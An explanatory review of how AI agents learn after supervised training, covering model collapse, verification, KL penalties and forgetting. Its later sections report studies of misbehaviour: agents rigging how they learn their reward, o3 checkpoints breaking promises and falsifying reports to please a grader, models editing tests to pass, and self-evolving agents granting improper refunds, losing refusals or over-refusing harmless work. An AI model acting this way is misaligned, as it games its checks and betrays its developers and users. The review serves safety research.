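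The better judge also didn't improve the model's accuracy at maths, which stayed roughly flat when Zhou used independent solutions as the reward. Rewarding truly correct answers raised accuracy by only about three points. These training runs were short, so longer ones might raise accuracy more.

Longer training can also expose faults that don't appear in a short run. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training a model on its own evaluations led to the same kind of collapse as majority voting, because the model learned to write incorrect solutions that the evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. These answers came from an outside source, unlike a second opinion from a similar model.

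### Retraining without a check

If developers skip the check and train each new model on whatever the previous one produced, quality can gradually decline, which is known as model collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, with proving that the variety in the data shrinks towards nothing if each round's output completely replaces the earlier data. A larger model doesn't prevent this.

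*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over rounds of training: samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse, as the example of a normal distribution (a bell curve) shows.

If we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution, fit a new one to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process with the new one, the variance tends to shrink. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The expected estimate is 1 − 1/100, or 99%, of the variance of the distribution that produced the samples. After 100 rounds, the expected variance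 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

A typical run ends lower than the average, near 13%, because a few runs with unusually large variances pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical run still falls to about 36% because the errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. The centre also moves by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the width shrinks to zero with probability 1 in a related case, a mixture of two normal distributions.

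Rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1% of the agency's real customers travel with a guide dog, and the agency trains its agent on invented customer requests that include guide dogs at the same rate. A batch of 100 invented requests has a 37% chance of including no guide dogs. If the next model learns only from such a batch, it and its successors may never produce a request with a guide dog again.

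### How much real or verified data is enough

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, shows that models collapse when each round's synthetic data replaces the previous data, because error keeps growing. If developers instead keep the original data and add each new batch to it, the error levels off.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose the 100 original records stay in the file and every round adds 100 samples from the latest fit. In round i, the new batch is 1/i of the file, so the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(100i²) instead of 1 − 1/100. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, even though real records make up 1% of the file after 100 rounds. The synthetic samples still add no information about the real distribution, so the fit is no better than one based on the original 100 records. The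 file also keeps growing, so training on all of it takes more compute each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that drawing more synthetic samples in each round can also slow or prevent collapse.

Adding new real data also works. If 10 of the 100 samples in every round are new real records, the expected variance of the bell curve settles at about 95% of its original value. More complicated models seem to need more real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) retrained diffusion models on artificial data with a known distribution. The models drifted steadily away from that distribution with 10% new real data in each round, but stayed stable with 90%.

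A rough calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose each round adds an error of ε and a share α of the data is new and real. The synthetic data carries over about 1 − α of the earlier error, so the total settles at no more than about ε/α. That limit is ten times the error of a single round when α is 10%, but only 1.1 times when α is 90%. For a bell curve, ten times the error is still acceptable because each round adds so little, which may not be true of a diffusion model.

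There is therefore probably no percentage that is safe for every model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives thresholds for how heavily training must weight newly collected real data, and the best weights. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that repeated training stays within a bounded distance of a stable point once the ratio of human to synthetic data is high enough. This result covers distributions over a fixed list of categories, which are much simpler than a language model's output.

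Verified synthetic data can replace some real data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset did much better than unverified synthetic data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written examples. How much verification helps depends on what the verifier knows. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) tested this with a generator of handwritten digit images. In the main experiments, the verifier had learned from many more real images than the generator, and the generator improved when its output was filtered. When the generator started with all 60,000 real training images, filtering prevented the collapse that occurred without it but did not improve the images.

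## How the supervised stage steers later learning

A verifier can only select among the answers an agent produces, and after the supervised stage an agent mostly does what its demonstrators did. If a travel agency's clerks never combined two airlines in one journey, a booking agent trained on their bookings will rarely try it, so checking the agent's bookings won't reveal how much money this could save.

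The weights from the supervised stage affect later learning in two ways. They are the starting point for further training, and they determine which actions the agent tries and so which results it can learn from. Developers can also link the stages in three other ways. They can penalize the agent for departing from its reference policy, which is its policy at the end of the supervised stage. They can train a reward or a success detector on the demonstrations. They can also keep some of the original examples in the later training data, which researchers call replay.

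### Habits that later training can build on

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two open three-billion-parameter models identical reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both models solved few puzzles at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

Even before this training, Qwen checked its results, dropped failing attempts, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits made the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on meaningless filler of the same length left it at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't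 help.

Training on solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well as training on correct ones, probably because answers in Countdown can be checked reliably. Reinforcement learning can weed out wrong answers later, but it can't reward a habit that the model never shows. A travel agency might likewise benefit from training its agent on sessions in which a clerk compared fares carefully but bought the wrong ticket. It would need an equally reliable check on bookings, because otherwise the agent would just learn to buy the wrong ticket.

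When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement without any Countdown examples, by training Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits. Training on text that showed few of them helped little. These results come from one puzzle and two small models, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

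A better starting point can help an agent even after its advantage in reward shrinks. *MidTool* (2026) reports that tool-using models with extra training before reinforcement learning adapted faster at first. The gap in reward later narrowed, but these models still did clearly better at the end on tests outside the training environment. Early experience, in which an agent first learns the results of its own actions, also gave later reinforcement learning a better start.

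### When there is nothing to reward

Many developers use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, and training compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is 0.8%.

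In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two simple operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Qu taught each operation separately, and the models learned both almost perfectly. But none of them solved any of 150 test problems that combined both operations in a sequence of two to four steps, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

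Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences, followed by the same reinforcement learning for all. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | No sequence examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
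| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The two Qwen models had learned every step, but reinforcement learning had nothing to reward until they were trained on a hundred examples of how to combine the steps. Gemma didn't need these examples because it occasionally solved a problem by luck. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and training built on those successes. A model that fails every problem on a small test may therefore still succeed often enough in training for reinforcement learning to work.

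*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports an experiment on how much exposure an agent needs before reinforcement learning. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, nearly all of which used one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo. Reinforcement learning then used that kind and a second kind equally. If the second kind had made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, the models failed to carry their skills over to it. With 1%, they succeeded even on problems that needed 20 operations, although the original examples of that kind had needed only two.

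The 1% amounted to 100 million tokens out of ten billion, and the threshold is probably different for other models and tasks. The travel agency can still learn from both experiments to include a few sessions of every kind it wants the agent to improve at, even if those sessions are simple.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If reinforcement learning can only reward what an agent already does sometimes, it may just make rare successes common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their original versions at k = 1, but the original versions overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion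 parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. With 128 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 72% chance of solving the second. If training moves these rates to 90% and 0.1%, average single-attempt accuracy rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 128 attempts falls to 12%.

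Lucky guesses explain little of the original models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the models' correct answers to the hardest school maths problems they had solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of the original model's 25 problems. They also tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions. It did better than its original version at every k, which suggests that the demonstrations had added something that reinforcement learning had not.

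In the experiment with artificial arithmetic, the model was originally trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found. But on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model rarely solved, reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised pass@128 by up to 42%. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability at the edge of what a model can do. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves when given many attempts.

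Qu also thinks the dispute comes from comparing models in different starting states. A model that already solves a problem fairly often can gain little except reliability, while one that knows the steps but rarely combines them can learn a new skill. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence. Yue and colleagues also used models that are now old, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result.

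### The pull of the reference policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy moves away from the reference policy. Let π_ref(y) be the reference policy's probability of a response y, let r(y) be the reward for that response, and let β be the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more.

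To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)).

Only the second term depends on π. The sum in it is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β).

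For two responses a and b, Z cancels, so the ratio of their probabilities is their ratio under the reference policy times e^((r(a) − r(b))/β). Suppose β = 0.1 and the clerks' way of handling a request is a million times as common as some better way. The two become equally likely when e^(10 × advantage) equals one million, which takes a reward advantage of 13.8/10, or about 1.4. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the advantage can be at most 1, which multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The better way would still be at least 45 times rarer than the usual one. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, its probability stays zero whatever its reward.

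The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but training may never find it. In a million attempts, an agent has only a 63% chance of trying a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. Until the agent tries it, the reward for that behaviour has no effect, however small the penalty.

If developers replace the reference policy with the newest policy after every round, the factor e^(reward/β) applies again each time, so ten full rounds with β = 1 allow as much change as one round with β = 0.1. Keeping the reference policy fixed limits the change more, but it preserves the clerks' faults along with their good habits.

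In theory, a penalty should also preserve variety, because two responses with the same reward keep their original proportions. But when Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@128 was much lower than without it, while accuracy on the first attempt was about the same. At that strength, a reward difference of 1 changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ at the optimum, so the penalty puts almost no limit on how far the model can move away from wrong answers. The penalty's weakness doesn't explain why the penalized model did worse, and real training was presumably far from the optimum.

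### What later training erases

Catastrophic forgetting can affect anything the supervised stage taught, including safety training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, with no penalty for departing from the original policy. They then tested older abilities unrelated to the new task. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened them.

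One hypothesis is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to where the model started. One test of this used handwritten digits. When the picture shows an even digit, the model has to name any even digit. If the original model sees a picture of a 4, it might give "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 10% and odd digits 30%. Removing the odd answers and keeping the ratio between the even ones gives 86% for "4" and 14% for "8". This policy is always right, and its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. If the model instead learns from a teacher that labels every even picture "8", it also becomes always right, but the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3.

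Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest such divergence. As β goes to zero, the penalized optimum approaches the same policy. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in it. The policies a neural network can represent may not form a convex set.

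In the digit experiment, the trained model's divergence from the original on the new task accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, or 96% when measured in the opposite direction. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. For the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. Developers can measure this divergence on the new task alone, which is useful because nobody can list everything a large model used to know.

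Supervised training can also cause little forgetting if the examples are close to what the model already produces. When the experimenters chose the correct labels closest to the original model's own answers, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, much as *STaR* does, had similar effects to reinforcement learning. An agency teaching its agent a new booking system might therefore do better to have the agent produce several bookings and train it on the correct ones than to train it on one clerk's preferred method. The link between divergence and forgetting is so far only a correlation, observed at moderate scale, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know what causes it inside the network.

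Replay protects old skills more directly. Suppose that in some situation 10% of the training examples are the clerks' originals and 90% are the agent's own accepted bookings. The best-fitting policy is then an average of the two, weighted 10 to 90, so the originals have only a weak influence. But replay also covers situations that the agent no longer meets. If no customer asks for a ferry all winter, a few old ferry sessions in the training data still directly protect the agent's knowledge of ferries, whereas a penalty measured on winter requests doesn't.

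Some indirect evidence suggests that supervised examples and reinforcement learning work well side by side. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that supervised training typically harmed general abilities and that reinforcement learning from the original model harmed them least. Running both in parallel avoided the loss usually seen with supervised training and solved the most problems within 32 attempts among methods that used one demonstration per problem. But those demonstrations were for the task the model was learning, so the experiment doesn't test how well replay preserves older skills.

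### A reward learned from demonstrations

So far, the reward has come from outside the supervised stage. Such a reward is difficult to write for a robot, because someone has to measure outcomes such as whether a block has moved to the right place. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) got the reward from the demonstrations. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to copy human operators and to predict, from a camera image and a goal, how many steps remained until the operator reached that goal.

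In the autonomous stage, a frozen copy of this model scores the robot's practice. If it predicts 30 remaining steps before a push and 26 after, the reward is 4. If the push sends the block the wrong way and the prediction rises from 30 to 40, the reward is −10. When the prediction falls below a very small number, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

In one test of pushing blocks around a table, adding 10% more robot time for this kind of practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. On real robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to 87–88% with about 3% more episodes. One person could watch all the robots, stepping in when a block fell off the table or the blocks at a station needed shuffling.

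The robots also learned a skill the demonstrations had not shown. The experimenters replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, as the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. The model's broad joint training on images and text was important. In a simulated version of the block task, reward models without it performed much worse.

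A learned reward of this kind pulls the robot towards its demonstrators even without a penalty. Let V be the negative of the predicted number of remaining steps, so that V is higher where the operators would finish sooner. With a discount factor γ, the reward equals

(1 − γ)V(next) + [γV(next) − V(now)].

The part in brackets speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The rest favours situations in which the operators did well, but the robot can still outperform the operators. In a simple navigation task, the demonstrations passed through five unnecessary points before heading to the goal, and practice with the learned reward soon produced nearly direct routes.

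The reward's accuracy is limited by what the demonstrations and cameras show. When a robot had to insert a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had gone all the way in, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a reward for true success. They also found that the robot could get worse if it kept practising after reaching its best performance. They don't know why, but a policy that trains for long enough against a fixed predictor may learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

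The travel agency could try the same idea by predicting how many steps remain until a booking is complete. In the clerks' sessions, a completed booking usually meant a satisfied customer, but an agent rewarded for completing bookings quickly might stop asking about baggage and leave some customers dissatisfied.

### Learning without demonstrations

Two well-known systems seem to show that an agent doesn't need a supervised stage. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without human games, starting with random moves and improving by playing against itself. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to solve difficult problems by reinforcement learning without first training on worked solutions.

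For AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go replaced the examples. They determine which moves are legal and who has won, and a computer can simulate them exactly. Self-play also gives the program useful feedback from its first game, because one player wins even when both move at random. As the program improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games at the right level of difficulty.

A booking agent that acted at random, with no supervised training to guide it, would rarely fill in a form correctly. If a form has ten fields with five options each, there are nearly ten million ways to fill it in, and perhaps only one is right. This is probably why reinforcement learning without a supervised stage failed almost completely on the WebShop shopping test.

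DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a weaker counterexample because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model, which had already learned to predict large amounts of text. Much of that text shows people solving problems, so predicting it is a form of imitation, even though nobody had checked that every example was correct. The contrast between Qwen and Llama on Countdown suggests how much a base model's habits can matter.

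DeepSeek replaced worked solutions with checkable answers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes its two rule-based rewards, one for a final answer that matches the known one and one for following the required format. Neither reward scores the reasoning, so the model is free to find its own way to the answer. Someone still has to supply problems whose answers a program can check.

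The method works less well when the base model lacks relevant experience. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare in unfamiliar domains or styles of reasoning. Yue and colleagues report that open projects in programming and visual reasoning usually start with an instruction-tuned model, because starting from the base model tends to be unstable and less effective. An agent can do without demonstrations if it has a readily available, accurate source of feedback and some chance of early success, but the travel agency has neither.

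### Whether an agent can learn by imitation how to keep learning

Demonstrations can give an agent skills and useful habits. Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether a model that trains only by imitation, and whose weights are then frozen, could also keep learning over years as a person does.

One argument holds that, in practice, a network with frozen weights can't continue another network's learning by imitating it. In its example, one network learns the video game Breakout over a million steps, from random play to expertise, while a second learns to predict each move. Once the second network's weights are frozen, it may play as well as the first did at any stage it saw. But to keep improving as the first would, it has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by working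 out the learning rule and running it, but a real network can represent only a far narrower range of processes.

The same argument for language models uses a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. To understand eigenvectors, it first has to understand matrices, which in turn requires other new ideas. A person would learn these over several weeks, her brain changing as she learned. The model's weights stay fixed as it reads, and it has only a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another. On this view, it could answer simple questions from the book but not extend the subject.

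One reply is that a model doesn't have to do all this in a single pass through its layers. It can write down an intermediate conclusion, read it back and build on it, which allows a much longer chain of reasoning. With a long enough context, its notes might substitute for changes to its weights, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that it can easily use. Sceptics answer that the model still has to understand the notes with its old weights, as it would a textbook. Supporters think that a good explanation can make a hard idea easy to understand, and that many jobs need few ideas that are new to the model.

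Both sides are mostly predicting what would happen. In some experiments, a network trained on records of another network's learning reportedly goes on to learn new tasks with its weights fixed. It is hard to tell whether such a network has learned how to learn or has only picked up the strategies in the records. A better test would cut off the records well before the first network mastered its game. If the second network then found strategies missing from the records, that would be strong evidence that it had learned how to learn.

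Another reply is that developers could build better imitators that keep adjusting their weights, with the sole aim of predicting what a person would do next, including what that person would have learned by then. Critics object that the update rule would then do the learning. Supporters accept that the system needs a good update rule, but see no reason why imitation couldn't select and refine one.

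The disagreement matters for trust as well as ability. If every update still aims to match what a careful clerk would do after another year in the job, the agent is still imitating, and the agency has some reason to expect it to behave like one. But the clerk's example no longer determines which goals the agent learns if the updates follow a reward instead.

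## Changes in goals and safety behaviour after the supervised stage

An agent can behave less safely because of true things it learns about its job. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that stored its past conversations with the customers' ratings and consulted them before replying to new customers. Its behaviour changed little for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and came to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60, its rate of unsafe replies had risen sharply.

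The stored record was accurate, since the refund did please the customer, and it probably made the agent better at predicting ratings. But a better world model improves behaviour only if the policy uses it to pursue the right goal. This agent pursued ratings at its employer's expense, and checking its predictions against results would not have revealed the problem.

Goal misgeneralization can leave an agent with the wrong goal at the end of the supervised stage. In the refund case, by contrast, the agent behaved acceptably at first and changed while it learned from its own outputs.

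### Learning a reward while earning it

Developers can let an agent learn its reward function, for example from people's answers to its questions, instead of fixing it in advance. If the agent also earns reward while it is learning the function, it can raise its score by steering what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when this happens.

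In their example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts that goal and scores 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts that goal and scores only 1, because medicine is harder. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and wants the highest final score, the child will ask the mother and learn nothing about which career is right.

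Now suppose that asking the mother also costs 1 point, whichever career is right:

| Action | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right | Goal adopted | Score by that goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either standard, but the child still asks the mother because that scores 9 instead of 1. The agent accepts a certain loss of one point to end up with the easier goal.

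In general, the agent picks the policy π that maximizes

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h),

where h is a complete history of actions and observations and R is a possible reward function. The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The policy affects which history occurs, and the history determines which reward function the agent adopts. Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process riggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn depends on its policy. They call it uninfluenceable if

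P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over possible environments μ. The history then matters only as evidence about the world. If the two parents always agree, for example, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change.

An agent can manipulate its goal even when it can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch this to a reward for its opponent winning. A reward for a white win and a reward for a black win are still equally likely, so the process isn't riggable. The agent will still make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

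An agent may also avoid learning what its goal is. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career choice on a small grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that asked neither treated the two careers as equally likely, so it valued fetching the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the goal the parents would have given it, fetching the money earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, was enough to produce this behaviour. A booking agent that learns what customers want from surveys might similarly survey only people who will say that only price matters.

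The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For instance, the agent could maximize the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but this doesn't change what that person would have written. In the simulations, agents with this kind of goal avoided the faults. However, developers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and people will want to modify it when they notice a mistake.

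### Siding with the grader

Most agents today don't maintain an explicit list of possible reward functions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned reward, and working out what the grader checks earns reward in almost every environment. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves just like one whose goal is to satisfy its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

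In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They took checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from different stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only the preferences and never showed a model acting on them, so that the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

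Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a programming task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

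The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, at four stages of the run. On average across 14 programming tests, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

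Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment, so finding nothing in another model could just mean that the documents hadn't worked. Still, the honesty result clearly shows better knowledge leading to worse conduct. During ordinary training, a model's beliefs about its grader tend to become more accurate, and a model that sides with its grader will use those beliefs to depart from its developers' wishes wherever the grader is wrong. Højmark and colleagues add that further training may not fix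 this, because it could teach the model what the grader now rewards and leave its preference for the grader intact.

### Losing safety on harmless tasks

Agents can also become less safe even when nothing in their new experience is harmful. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful change in a self-evolving agent, and they tested for it in each of the four parts of themselves that such agents can change.

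Absolute-Zero trains a model's weights by having the model write and solve its own programming problems, with rewards based on running the code. After this training, four Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters gave safe responses to 400 harmful requests less often, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models were also tested on requests for malicious software, and their refusal rates fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning leaves older abilities nearly unchanged, but this evidently doesn't always extend to refusals, especially in models that initially refused less than a third of requests for malicious software.

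Memory alone had a greater effect on a much larger model. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies, while its weights stayed fixed. With these strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious software, down from 99.4%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before, on all three benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the rate on one web benchmark rose from 37% to 51%. Any long addition to a prompt might distract a model from its safety training, so the experimenters also tried replacing the stored experience with extra instructions of the same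 length. The rate was then 38%, so most of the increase came from the content of the memories.

Experience from completed tasks gives an agent no examples of when to stop. A booking agent's memory of a thousand successful purchases, for instance, doesn't include refusing to buy a ticket on a stolen card. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. However, some of this change came from the agents becoming more capable. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, the memories had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it now completed harmful tasks that it had previously failed at.

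The agents could also store refusals. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks, and memories of refusing them held down the rate of harmful actions. But the agents also began to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks.

Shao and colleagues studied workflow changes by letting a program optimize how an agent answered programming questions. The program chose a seemingly harmless workflow in which the agent wrote three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for malicious software requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful.

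The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents built on eight leading models from 2025 made a tool for one task, then reused or handled it unsafely in a second task 65.5% of the time. This shows that a tool can carry a flaw into a new setting, but the study did not compare these agents with agents that wrote new code each time, and those agents might have been just as careless.

### How much the repairs restored

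Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. For weights, they added a short round of safety training after self-training. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For workflow, they added an instruction to the combining step to pay attention to safety.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair | Share of loss restored |
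|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7-billion-parameter model) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory (coding agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory (service, sales, medicine, finance) | Unsafe replies | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The third row comes from 40 cases with histories that the experimenters wrote to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the 71.8% figure is weak evidence of how often real memories would mislead an agent. Instructions seem to be a weak remedy, though they helped more when agents had to judge software from the internet containing hidden malicious code. Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of these projects when explicitly asked to assess safety, up from 7.3%, but still accepted nearly a third.

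Deleting a memory should work better than warning the agent about it. If the weights haven't changed, an agent without its notes is the agent that the developers tested. But the agent also loses everything useful in the notes, and deletion doesn't remove tools or messages it has already sent to others.

### Drift without an attacker

Suppose a customer praises the booking agent for putting all her details on a visa form, and the agent writes itself a rule to include full traveller details in future. The rule is sensible for visas but harmful when the agent reserves a restaurant table and sends the restaurant her passport number.

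*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for failures of this kind. Its 48 task sequences take place in a simulated workspace for a personal assistant, with linked emails, calendars, and financial and health records. In the first part of a sequence, the agent does ordinary jobs, gets feedback and may rewrite its operating rules, memory procedures or tools. Nobody tries to corrupt it. The experimenters then stop it from changing and give it new tasks, all of which it can complete safely. A copy that never changed itself does the same tasks for comparison.

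The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unevolved copies. They also failed the safety criteria in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies failed in none. This difference in safety failures is largely due to the design, because the experimenters kept tests that the unevolved agent passed, then revised them to find versions that only the evolved agent failed. The results prove that such failures exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

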